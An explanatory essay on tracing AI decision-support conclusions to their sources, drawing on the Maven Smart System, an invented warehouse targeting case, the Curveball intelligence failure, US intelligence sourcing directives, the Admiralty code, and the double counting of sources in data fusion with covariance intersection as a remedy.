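# Data Provenance and Human Oversight of AI Analysis

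## What does it mean to trace an AI system's conclusion to its sources?

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses information and makes a recommendation, while a person, the reviewer, decides whether to accept, reject or question it. Hospitals use such systems to flag suspicious scans, and armed forces use them to find targets. The reviewer often sees only a probability, a label on a map or a proposed course of action. That conclusion may rest on satellite images, intercepted messages, databases, written reports and the outputs of other models. The reviewer usually collected none of this material and may never have seen it. Tracing the conclusion to its sources means working back to that material and finding out what happened to it along the way.

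That history is usually called provenance. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard data model, defines it as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities behind a piece of data, which helps others judge whether to trust the data. The reasons for producing the data matter too. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, gives crime figures as an example. Police officers decide which incidents to record and which to settle with a verbal warning, so the figures partly measure the officers' habits. The guide warns that a team that later cleans such data without understanding this background can remove its meaning.

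Lineage is the part of provenance that software records, namely the chain of inputs and processing steps behind an output. Usage varies, however. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on language models, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) use "provenance" only for the origin of data and "lineage" for its later transformations, and complain that people confuse the two. The broader sense of provenance, which covers both, suits a reviewer better, because an outdated photograph and an incorrect conversion of map coordinates can each undermine the same conclusion.

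Most of these systems also perform data fusion, which combines several sources into one estimate or picture. The term comes from military engineering. *Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991), a glossary for American defence laboratories, describes a process that associates, correlates and combines data to refine estimates of where things are and what they are, and then to assess situations and threats. Suppose a radar picks up a vehicle at 14:02 and a drone camera films one at 14:05. The software first puts both observations on a common clock and map, which White calls alignment. It then scores the hypothesis that they show the same vehicle, which is association, before merging them into one position. The single vehicle an operator sees on the map is therefore based on two observations and a guess that they match. White's higher levels of fusion move further from the sensor data, assessing the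 relationships between objects and then an enemy's intent and capacity to do harm.

Another provenance problem in AI, identifying which texts and images a model learned from, gets much more public attention. Hohensinner and colleagues explain that it is a separate problem because training data shape a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the weights carry no link back to the documents. One public training set, FineWeb, contains 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Connecting a generated sentence to particular items in a collection that large is a research problem. By contrast, documents supplied to a trained model with a question leave its weights unchanged. Software can log exactly which documents were supplied, but the log does not establish which ones the model used.

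Tracing a conclusion to its sources means establishing why a system reached that particular conclusion, such as the rating it gave one building on one day. Training data are only indirectly relevant. A reviewer may well want to know which model labelled an image and how often it mislabels such images, but does not need a list of every image the model was trained on.

### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, shows how many data sources an AI system can draw on. It grew out of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017 to bring AI to military users, at first mainly to review drone video that nobody had time to watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on public demonstrations, journalism and unpublished Palantir documents. It cites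 the journalist Katrina Manson's figure of 179 data sources for the system at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since.

A system such as Maven draws on drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents, and gives the user one map. According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and blue boxes mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a detected object and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can propose and rank the options. The user can then order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. The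 2024 paper sorts decision-support systems by whether they describe a situation, predict what will happen or prescribe what to do, and adds that one system can do several of these jobs. Maven plainly describes and prescribes, since it maps possible targets and can rank the options for striking them.

Before analysts had a single map, they worked much more slowly, consulting disconnected systems and in some cases carrying printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, has said that they spent about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. That process isn't worth bringing back, but an analyst who walked to a terminal for a printout knew which terminal it came from. With a single map, analysts lose that knowledge unless the software records where each piece of data came from.

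According to CSIS, language models let users ask questions in ordinary language, suggest courses of action, and look for patterns over time across thousands of computer-vision detections. One tool, Maven Threads, works on documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people build functions on top of language models without writing code. This added layer makes conclusions harder to trace to their sources. A yellow box appears on the image it came from, but a sentence summarising several thousand boxes isn't attached to any particular image, so a reader who doubts it has to find out which boxes it covers.

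The model that produced the sentence can also change. Anthropic's Claude had supplied these functions before the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in 2026, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. The same question about the same data could go through different models a few months apart, so the model's name and version belong in the answer's lineage.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official as saying that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by late September. Another official said that it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. That averages roughly 340 a day, and CSIS puts the total for the first 24 hours at more than 1,000. CSIS also holds that such systems speed up targeting without loss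 of analytical rigour, but its figures cover speed, volume and staffing, not how well anyone understood the basis for a particular target.

### A warehouse at 88%

In an invented case much smaller than anything Maven handles, a system rates a warehouse 88% likely to hold weapons and prompts an officer to approve that conclusion. The screen shows only the 88% figure.

The estimate started at 10%, a number from a site record that rests on a six-year-old image. (Stale or mistaken site data are a real hazard, as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, showed.) Reports of weapons in the building from an agent, an allied intelligence service and a newspaper then raised the estimate. The system counted them as three separate pieces of evidence, but the allied service and the newspaper were both repeating the agent.

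So one person claims to have seen something, and the calculation counted that person as three sources. This is called false corroboration, where reports seem to confirm each other but share one origin, and it accounts for most of the rise from 10% to 88%. The agent may still be right that there are weapons in the warehouse. But the officer cannot tell from the screen that the evidence consists of one informant and an old picture. An officer who knew that might reasonably want a new image before acting.

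### Where the trail can break

Provenance can change the officer's decision only if a person or system records it, an interface displays it, and the reviewer checks it and acts on the results. Any one of these steps can fail while the others work as designed.

Recording fails if the system keeps the 88% but discards the links to the site record and the three reports. It can also fail before the software is involved. If the allied service passed on its report without naming a source, perhaps to protect one, the recipients have no shared origin to record.

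A full provenance record, meaning all the stored data about origin and processing, can also sit in a database that the officer never sees. The provenance display is the part of the record that the interface shows the user, and in the warehouse case it is empty. A partial display could be worse. A line reading "three supporting reports" would be true but incomplete, and it would make the officer more confident for the wrong reason.

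Even when a display puts every report one click away, the officer still has to open and read three documents and notice that two of them rely on the third. At several hundred targets a day, this takes considerable time and effort. People also tend to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence themselves, which psychologists call automation bias, so the officer may not open the reports even when there is time.

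Opening it and seeing the problem helps only if the officer can hold the decision, ask for a new image or send the estimate back, and does not sign anyway because the queue is long and a superior is waiting. Unless someone also corrects the site record, which is easy to forget, the next reviewer will start from the same 10% and the same old image.

The main reason to distinguish these steps is that they call for different remedies. Better logging does not help an officer who has only twenty seconds per decision, and extra time is no use if nobody stored the link the officer needs to check. Evidence about one step also reveals little about the others, since a system can log every input without anyone reading the log.

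### Is visible provenance necessary for oversight?

The officer's job in the warehouse case is a form of human oversight, which requires more than having a person present. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. It involves monitoring the system and intervening when something is wrong, and it is effective if it makes harms fewer or milder. They add that to intervene, a person must understand enough to see when to act and have enough control to do it. When people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so, human control is an illusion.

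A mandatory signature does not solve this problem. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a required approval a gate because no decision can be issued without it, however routine the approval has become. The term describes the officer's position in the process, not whether the officer could recognise a bad conclusion. Baum and Laux argue that the right position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient. The officer also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

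What else would the officer need? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing, list four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the ways to reduce it
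- self-control, which includes being alert and free enough to follow through on a decision
- fitting intentions, in plain words wanting to prevent the harm

Seeing the sources affects an overseer's epistemic access but does not directly help meet the other requirements for oversight. An officer who can read all three reports but has no authority to stop the process is still not overseeing it.

Visible provenance is therefore not sufficient for meaningful oversight, but the weaker claim that it is necessary is still worth testing. If that claim is right, the officer who approves an 88% figure without seeing its sources is not exercising meaningful oversight, even if the procedure calls it that.

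Experiments in which people ignore sources that are right in front of them are evidence that seeing the sources is not sufficient for catching bad conclusions, but they do not show that it is unnecessary. To show that, one would need a reviewer who reliably catches bad conclusions without ever seeing the sources. For example, the officer might send a drone to look at the warehouse, or might know from long records how often the system's 88% turns out to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues leave some room for this, since they ask only for enough knowledge to reduce the risk.

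It also matters who needs to see the sources. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight often involves several people at different levels of an organisation. An analyst might be able to read the reports behind the 88% when the officer who signs cannot. Whether that is good enough depends on things such as whether the officer would think to ask and whether the decision could wait for an answer.

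## How do intelligence analysts document their sources?

American intelligence agencies have had written rules for showing readers the sources behind a conclusion since 2007, ten years before Project Maven began. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's spy agencies, issues these rules as numbered Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). ICD 203 sets general standards for analysis, and ICD 206 covers how to cite and describe sources. The current versions of both date from 2015.

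Both directives apply to the reports that analysts write for readers such as generals and cabinet members. They may not cover a figure on an officer's screen, which is a different kind of product. But someone reading an analyst's report is in much the same position as the officer in the warehouse case.

### Curveball

U.S. intelligence agencies adopted common standards after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, according to a May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The Iraq assessment relied largely on one informant.

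In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior policymakers, which concluded that Iraq had biological weapons. In the late 1990s they had said only that it could have them. Iraq's dual-use factories and its failure to account for old stockpiles contributed to the change. But the WMD Commission, which investigated the intelligence failure for President George W. Bush and reported in March 2005, found that reports of mobile production units had been instrumental. Those reports came mainly from an Iraqi codenamed Curveball, who later proved to be a fabricator. He had turned up in a German refugee centre in 1999 and brought himself to the attention of German intelligence, according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington.

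The Commission called it a major failure that the Pentagon's human-intelligence service had not even tried to validate Curveball's reporting. Signs of trouble had emerged well before the estimate, but the analysts discounted them because they were too attached to a source who fitted their assumptions. The Commission found no indication, though, that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and said that they had told the president what they mistakenly believed.

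A reader of the estimate needed to know that nobody had validated Curveball and that the biological weapons judgment depended mostly on him. Even senior CIA officials did not know both facts. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* recounts that James Pavitt, who ran the agency's clandestine service, told the Commission he knew of "handling problems" with Curveball but did not know that Curveball was the dominant source for the biological weapons assessments. Around midnight before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations, a CIA officer phoned the agency's director, George Tenet, and warned him against relying on Curveball. By the officer's account, Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet and his deputy told the Commission that they did not recall receiving such warnings.

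Pavitt's gap in knowledge is the most instructive because analysts can reasonably use a doubtful source for one detail among many, or rely heavily on one good source. Someone who knows only that a source is doubtful, or only that the analysis relies heavily on him, has no particular reason to object.

### Likelihood and confidence

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of politics, based on all available intelligence, and consistent with nine "tradecraft standards". The first is that analysts should identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality and credibility, such as the age of the information, possible deception by an adversary, and a source's access, motives and bias. Validation is another of these factors, and nobody attempted it with Curveball.

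The other eight standards require analysts to explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, consider alternative explanations, address what matters to the customer, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, be accurate, and use pictures where they help.

The standard on uncertainty applies to the 88% on the officer's screen. ODNI divides likelihood into seven bands with fixed wording, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%), and 88% is "very likely" or "highly probable". Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for the judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

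An analyst who accepted the warehouse figure would therefore write that the building very likely holds weapons, and state separately how much confidence the evidence supports. One informant and a six-year-old image would hardly justify high confidence. An analyst who noticed the shared origin would also lower the 88%. The officer's screen showed a likelihood but no confidence level.

An equally important rule is that analysts should state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were false. In the warehouse case, the argument depends on the assumption that the three reports are independent.

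Most of this is phrased as what analytic products "should" do. ICD 203 does require agencies to evaluate their own products against the standards every year, and an ombuds office takes complaints from analysts about bias or political pressure. These checks on the agencies come too late to help the reader of a particular report.

### Citations, descriptors and summaries

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) contains the detailed rules and provides four ways to present information about sources.

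A source reference citation is a numbered endnote that gives the document's originator, date, title, page and classification, along with an identifier that lets a cleared reader find it. An analyst must supply one whenever the text cites a source directly, with words such as "according to", and whenever a specific part of the analysis depends on a source, including judgments, estimates, alternative hypotheses and confidence levels. The citation should point to the most original source that has the information in usable form. In the warehouse case, an analyst who knew that the newspaper was repeating the agent would cite the agent's report, not the article. This is a good rule, but it only works if the analyst can tell which sources are repeating others.

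A citation lets a reader find a source but may reveal little about how good it is. Analysts therefore add a source descriptor, a short statement of what affects the source's quality and credibility. The descriptor should appear in the main text, where readers will see it without turning to the endnotes. Otherwise, it must go in the citation. Analysts also use descriptors when information is much older or newer than the document that contains it. For example, if a clerk updated the warehouse's site record last month, a citation would carry last month's date, and only a descriptor would reveal that the image behind the record is six years old.

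Analysts must take the descriptor for a secret source from the original report, and if they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. This stops them from making a source seem more reliable without telling readers. It also means that a descriptor is only as accurate as what the collecting agency wrote. If the agency never tested an informant and did not say so, an analyst could copy its description faithfully and still mislead readers.

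Appended reference citations cover material that an analyst considered but did not affect the conclusion, such as background reading or a conversation with an outside expert. They are optional and go in a separate list after the endnotes. An analyst may not add them merely to show how much research went into the report. Keeping them separate is useful because a long list of documents looks like strong evidence, and a reader can't otherwise tell which ones affected the conclusion.

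The source summary statement should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which sources matter most to the key judgments, and which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. A report on the warehouse could have three accurate citations, each with a fair descriptor, and still leave the officer believing there were three witnesses when there was only one. An analyst would explain this in the summary. Pavitt could also have learned from such a summary how much depended on Curveball.

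ODNI requires the endnotes but only "strongly encourages" these summaries, though it considers them more important as the sources become more numerous and complex. An analyst can therefore comply fully with ICD 206 while leaving out the summary, which is the statement most likely to expose false corroboration. The reason may be practical, since an endnote takes a few minutes, while a summary requires working out how all the sources relate, which is slow and open to dispute.

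### When the sourcing can be late or missing

ICD 206 applies only to the product types that each agency designates with ODNI's agreement. These can include papers, databases, graphics and interactive publications, but they must come from the agency's analysts, pass its review and go to readers outside it. A target recommendation that software generates inside a military command does not fit this description well. The directive does not make clear whether any of Maven's outputs count.

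An agency can also request a written exemption for a whole type of product if it expects mission-critical circumstances to consistently prevent compliance. In an emergency, such as a crisis or a time-sensitive or unit-level military operation, ODNI lets analysts send out a report without full sourcing, then reissue it with the sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. That limit is reasonable for a policy paper that people will consult for months, but the whole of Operation Epic Fury lasted only 38 days. The limit is useless for a strike because the sourcing could arrive long after the attack.

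The directive also covers sources that might disappear, such as web pages, phone calls and chat sessions. The agency must normally keep a record of them for at least a year. For a product with a stated time horizon, it keeps the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. That is long enough for most inquiries into a recent mistake, but it may not be for a site record that people use for six years.

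### When the source must stay hidden

Agencies leave out some details about sources because an informant can die if the wrong person reads a description of him. ICD 206 therefore makes all sourcing subject to the rules on classification. An analyst may omit parts of an endnote that are more highly classified than the report itself, as long as someone with the right clearance can still find the source. A version for readers with lower clearance may include only an unclassified identifier, in effect a serial number, and versions for the public include no sourcing.

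An officer can still learn much of what matters from a descriptor that doesn't name the source. It might read "a source with direct access to the building, whose earlier reports have mostly proved accurate". But if only four people have keys to the warehouse, "direct access" could be enough to identify the agent, and a careful analyst would write something vaguer. The more unusual a source's position, the less an analyst can safely reveal in the descriptor, and sources in unusual positions are often more valuable.

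Disclosing how many sources there are is usually less dangerous than disclosing who they are. An analyst could have told readers of the Iraq estimate that its case for mobile laboratories rested mostly on one unvalidated person, without giving his codename or saying which country was talking to him. The warehouse case is harder, because explaining that the allied service and the American agency are relying on the same agent would reveal something about that agent and about the ally, who may have asked for secrecy. A citation for a report from an allied service may name only the country it came from. If the ally never revealed its source, the analyst can state only that fact in the descriptor, but it is worth including.

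ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, known as ICD 208, covers reports that are shared with readers who have less access. Agencies often add a "tearline" version, a less secret text that recipients can detach and share. ODNI requires the facts, judgments, confidence levels and expressions of probability in a sanitised version to match those in the original. This prevents an agency from telling two audiences different things. But a reader with lower clearance gets the conclusion with the same stated confidence, and may get much less of the information needed to question it.

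As a partial remedy, ODNI says analysts should use the least secret reporting available when several reports contain similar information of similar credibility. If no such report exists, someone with the right clearance has to check on the reader's behalf. The serial number helps, provided the reader knows whom to ask and has time to wait for an answer.

### The Admiralty code

The Admiralty code, which NATO forces use, is a much shorter way of describing a source. It takes its name from British naval intelligence and consists of a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of the particular piece of information.

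| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The scales are meant to be independent. An improbable rumour from a usually reliable agent would be graded B5, and a known liar's report would be graded E1 if a satellite image confirmed it. F and 6 mean that the evaluator has no basis for a judgment, as with a new informant, so they are not the worst grades.

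In practice, people find it hard to rate the two scales independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment*, examined ratings by US Army personnel and found that the great majority were matching pairs such as B2 and C3. Some matching is expected, since good sources tend to supply good information. But if nearly every B comes with a 2, the number adds very little to the letter.

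The ratings also mean different things to different people. Samet (1975), in *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence*, asked Army officers to translate them into numbers. The officers' answers varied widely, and generally depended more on the credibility of the information than on the reliability of the source. An evaluator who rates a report C3 therefore can't know what probability the next reader will assign to its being true. Both studies are old, and they concern how people interpret the grades, not whether the grades predicted which reports were correct.

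The top grade for credibility, "confirmed by other sources", is only as reliable as the evaluator's knowledge of where those sources got their information. In the warehouse case, the allied report and the newspaper article would seem to confirm the agent's report, so an evaluator could change the grade from 2 to 1 even though nobody had learned anything new. The code has no symbol to show that sources share an origin, and later readers who see only the grade cannot discover the mistake.

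Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, argue that such scales mask subjective judgments instead of guiding them. They recommend that evaluators give a numerical probability that the information is accurate, talk more with the analysts who use it, and revise the estimate as new information arrives. A number would at least remove the confusion over what "probably true" means. But like B2, it would not give the reasons behind the rating, and the officer with the 88% already has a number. A descriptor takes longer to read, but it can include the reason for doubt.

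### Open sources and AI output

In December 2024 ODNI issued a more specific standard, ICS 206-01, for material that is public or for sale, such as news articles, social media posts and commercial satellite images. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. The standard applies both to reports based only on open sources and to those that also use secret ones. It also includes instructions for citing AI.

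Data often passes through several companies before an analyst buys it. One firm might gather posts from several social networks, add estimated locations and sell the result as a single feed. When the seller is not the original source, the citation should include who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and what anyone has changed or added, as Pangea Research explains in its account of the standard. That would help an analyst notice when two commercial feeds contain the same posts. It depends on the seller disclosing where its data came from, which some risk-assessment platforms don't do.

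Pangea Research reads the standard as treating AI tools as sources and calling for enough detail that a reader can judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. For a program that identifies objects in images, this includes its training data, its accuracy and the confidence threshold the analyst chose. For a language model, it includes the version, the prompt and any standing instructions, since changing any of these can change the answer. A compliance checklist in *ICS 206–01*, by the blogger Ervin Zubic, adds precision, the share of a tool's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that it finds.

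Chris Rasmussen, ODNI's senior adviser on open-source intelligence, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that as analysts consume more "inferences or judgments or scores" from AI, the guidance lets them cite those and how they were determined. The warehouse's 88% is one such score. With a citation of this kind, the officer would know which model and version produced it and how often that model is right.

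That would be an improvement, but it would describe the tool rather than the evidence. A model with an excellent record could still have based this estimate on one informant counted three times. The officer would also need citations for the site record and the three reports. ICD 206's preference for the most original source also supports citing these documents, because a model that summarises a document is rarely the origin of its contents.

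One of the standard's examples has a similar weakness. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by Mason for the software company Babel Street, reproduces two of the standard's sample source descriptors. The first, for a think tank's website, notes that the site's writers do original research but often write from the think tank's policy position. The second, for a generative AI tool, gives the tool's name and the prompt, which asked for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. The prompt helps a reader repeat the exercise. But the descriptor does not record whether the answer was accurate or whether anyone looked up the *National Geographic* articles, and a model's citation does not prove that the source supports the statement.

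### Rules for AI since 2025

While ICS 206-01 covers what analysts write, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505, issued in January 2025 and later amended) covers the systems they use. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. They must also keep data traceable between a system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Staff remain responsible for conclusions they reach with AI, and must be able to review, challenge and reject a system's recommendations. A central registry is to hold information about the models in use, which should help when an agency replaces one model with another.

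These are the right requirements for the officer in the warehouse case, but they apply only where practicable. That is a large qualification, because someone has to decide what is practicable and the directive sets no minimum. The directive also requires that people who receive data that AI produced or substantially influenced be told so, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. The officer would learn only that software was involved from a watermark, which the officer already knew, and no one could use it to trace the data back to the agent.

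If an AI system could reveal or recreate secret data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that data, although staff may apply a different marking where existing guidance justifies it. When a system draws on well over a hundred data sources, a single highly classified source could prevent most of the people who need the system's outputs from seeing any of them. Agencies will want to mark outputs lower so that officers can use them, but those officers would then see conclusions drawn from sources they are not allowed to open.

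All of these rules could change. In April 2026 ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included every directive described here, but with a notice that the policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". ODNI was also developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). The May 2026 article in The Cipher Brief argues that sourcing standards should cover the data an AI system used, the prompts and the reasons for choosing the model, and that agencies should build the standards into the tools. It also criticizes the rules for being extremely detailed on endnote formatting but thin on visual products, so that a very polished graphic can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports.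 A map with yellow boxes on it could easily have that effect.

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite insights from AI, according to a June 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The piece raises the question of how to distinguish an AI's synthesis from a human analyst's judgment. ICD 203 already requires analysts to separate information from judgment, but a fluent AI summary can blend the two in a single sentence. If an analyst copies that sentence into a report, even with a correct citation to the model, the reader can't tell which part of it came from a source. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

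## What happens to the trail when many sources are combined?

Intelligence agencies' sourcing rules are written for analysts who have the source documents and can cite them. When software has already combined the material, the analyst may receive only the result. Tracing that result back to the originals then depends on what the software kept.

Data fusion is meant to reduce a mass of material to something a person can use, so it has to leave things out. This becomes a problem when it omits facts a reviewer would need to check the result.

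### What each step leaves out

*Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004), a paper on the standard military model of fusion, describes a network of processing nodes. Each node aligns, associates and merges its inputs, as in the earlier example of the radar and the drone, and can then pass its estimate to another node as input.

Suppose the agent in the warehouse case reported in May that in March, from across the road, he had seen long crates that might have held rifles. The first step, alignment, reduces this report to a building number, a category and a date. "Weapons present" fits the category field, but there is no field for "might have" or "from across the road". If the form has room for only one date, it could well be the May filing date, which would make the sighting look two months more recent than it is.

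The second step is association, in which the software decides which records refer to the same thing. The agent gave a street, the allied service gave coordinates and the newspaper named the company that owns the building. One match might be nearly certain and another much less so, but once the software has attached all three records to one warehouse, it usually keeps no record of the doubt or of the neighbouring building that was the second-best match. Association also groups records by what they describe and doesn't establish who first observed it, so the three records go on to the next step as three, even if all of them originated with one person.

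The third step combines the records into a single figure that doesn't show what each one contributed. Llinas and colleagues point out that most common fusion methods treat all sources the same, optimistically assuming that they are equally reliable. Such a method gives an anonymous tip the same weight as a report from an informant with a long record of accuracy.

Observation dates also matter. If one report describes an empty warehouse and another a full one, either one of them is wrong or a delivery arrived in between. The old belief should be revised if there was an error, but kept as history alongside a new one if there was a delivery. Llinas and colleagues regard telling these cases apart as one of the open problems when many sources report on a changing world. Software that has lost the observation dates is unlikely to manage this and may simply use whichever report arrived last.

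Finally, the node passes on its estimate, often without the inputs, and the next node may treat it as a fresh measurement. Llinas and colleagues propose attaching a "pedigree" to each message, containing whatever the receiving node needs to keep its calculations sound. They intended it for software. A human reviewer would want more information, but a pedigree for either reader should include the origin of each input.

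### Three reports from one agent

The warehouse estimate started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each report multiplied the odds by 4, because such a report was four times as likely if the building held weapons as if it did not. After three reports the odds were 64 to 9, which is a probability of 64/73, or 88%.

Multiplying by 4 a second time is correct only if, given the first report, the second is still four times as likely when weapons are present as when they are absent. A report from an informant who looked into the building independently meets that condition. A newspaper that copies the agent would print the same story whether the agent was right or wrong, so its multiplier is 1. The allied report has a multiplier of 1 for the same reason, so the correct odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

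| Reports behind the estimate | Odds | Probability of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One agent, however many repeats | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent informants | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent informants | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| Five independent informants | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

If two more newspapers repeated the story and the software counted them too, the screen would show 99%, although nobody had learned anything new about the warehouse. At 31%, by contrast, the warehouse probably holds no weapons.

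The 31% figure is right only if the allied service and the newspaper added no information. If the allied service had questioned the agent again, or had checked that he could see the loading bay from where he stood, its report should get a multiplier somewhat above 1. The true figure would then lie between 31% and 64%, and only someone who knew what the allied service had done could estimate where.

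### An outdated starting figure

Suppose the building became a furniture shop four years ago, two years after the image behind the 10% was taken, and a current image would justify a starting figure of only 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The agent's report would raise those odds to 4 to 99, or about 4%. If an army unit had moved in instead and a current image justified 50%, the same report would raise that to 80%.

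Later reports do not reveal this fault. Each one multiplies the existing odds, so a starting figure that is wrong by a factor of 11, as in the furniture shop case, produces final odds that are wrong by a factor of 11. Ten independent informants would make the error harmless by pushing any of these starting figures close to 100%, but the warehouse has only one. Correcting only the double counting would give 31%, which is still about eight times too high if the building is now a shop.

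### Data incest

Engineers who build sensor networks call the double-counting fault data incest or rumour propagation. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, explain it with restaurant reviews. A customer posts a poor rating, which influences a second customer to post one too. The first customer comes back, takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another poor one. The first customer has in effect counted their own original opinion twice, and the site's overall rating becomes biased and overconfident.

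The loop can run much faster between machines. *State Estimation* (2026), a textbook, describes two connected robots that take turns sending each other their estimates. Each robot combines what it receives with its own estimate as if the two were independent. The uncertainty of an estimate is measured by its variance, which is roughly the average squared error. If each robot starts with its own independent estimate of a vehicle's position, with a variance of 4, the first message correctly reduces the second robot's variance to 2. When the second robot sends that result back, the first robot's variance drops to 1.33. Two more messages reduce the variance to 0.8 and then 0.5. Neither robot has looked at the vehicle again, so neither variance should be below 2.

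This can also happen without a loop. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), another textbook, also lists estimates that reuse the same map or the same starting assumptions. In the warehouse case, the allied service might have started its assessment from the same site record. Combining its assessment with the American one would then count the six-year-old image twice, even if the two services shared no informants.

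As one remedy, the textbook suggests comparing a system's actual errors with the errors its stated uncertainty implies. That works for a robot, which makes thousands of estimates and keeps getting new measurements to compare them with. It is much less useful for an assessment of a single warehouse that nobody will enter until after the decision.

Hamdi and Krishnamurthy show that an administrator can remove data incest exactly, but only when the pattern of who passed information to whom meets certain conditions. They also assume the administrator knows that pattern, which is often unrealistic. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives the example of cars, pedestrians, ground stations and satellites that all exchange estimates, where it quickly becomes impossible to track which sensor supplied what. A network of informants, allied services and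 newspapers is even harder to trace, because some of its members keep their sources secret.

### Fusing without knowing the origins

Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates when nobody knows how far their errors are related. For a single quantity, such as a position along a road, take two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂. The combined variance P and estimate x are:

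1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω·x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)·x₂/P₂]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software normally chooses it to make P as small as possible. The formula for independent estimates is the same without the two weights: 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂.

If two estimates each have a variance of 4, the formula for independent estimates adds their inverse variances, 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which gives a combined variance of 2. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the inverse variances, which is 1/4 whatever the weight, so the variance stays at 4. In *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, Graf (2026) works through the same case with variances of 1 and explains that if the second estimate is a copy of the first, it adds no information, so the smaller variance would be unjustified.

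Covariance intersection guarantees that the combined estimate's stated variance is never smaller than the real one, provided the same was true of the estimates that went in. It protects against counting a source twice, but it cannot correct a source whose stated variance was already too small.

This protection sacrifices a lot of precision when the sources really are independent. Combining four independent sensors, each with a variance of 4, could achieve a variance of 1, but covariance intersection would still give 4, no better than one sensor alone. Given two estimates with variances of 1 and 4, it keeps the better one and ignores the other, a case in which Forsling and colleagues say "no actual fusion" takes place. Combining the two as independent sources would have given a variance of 0.8.

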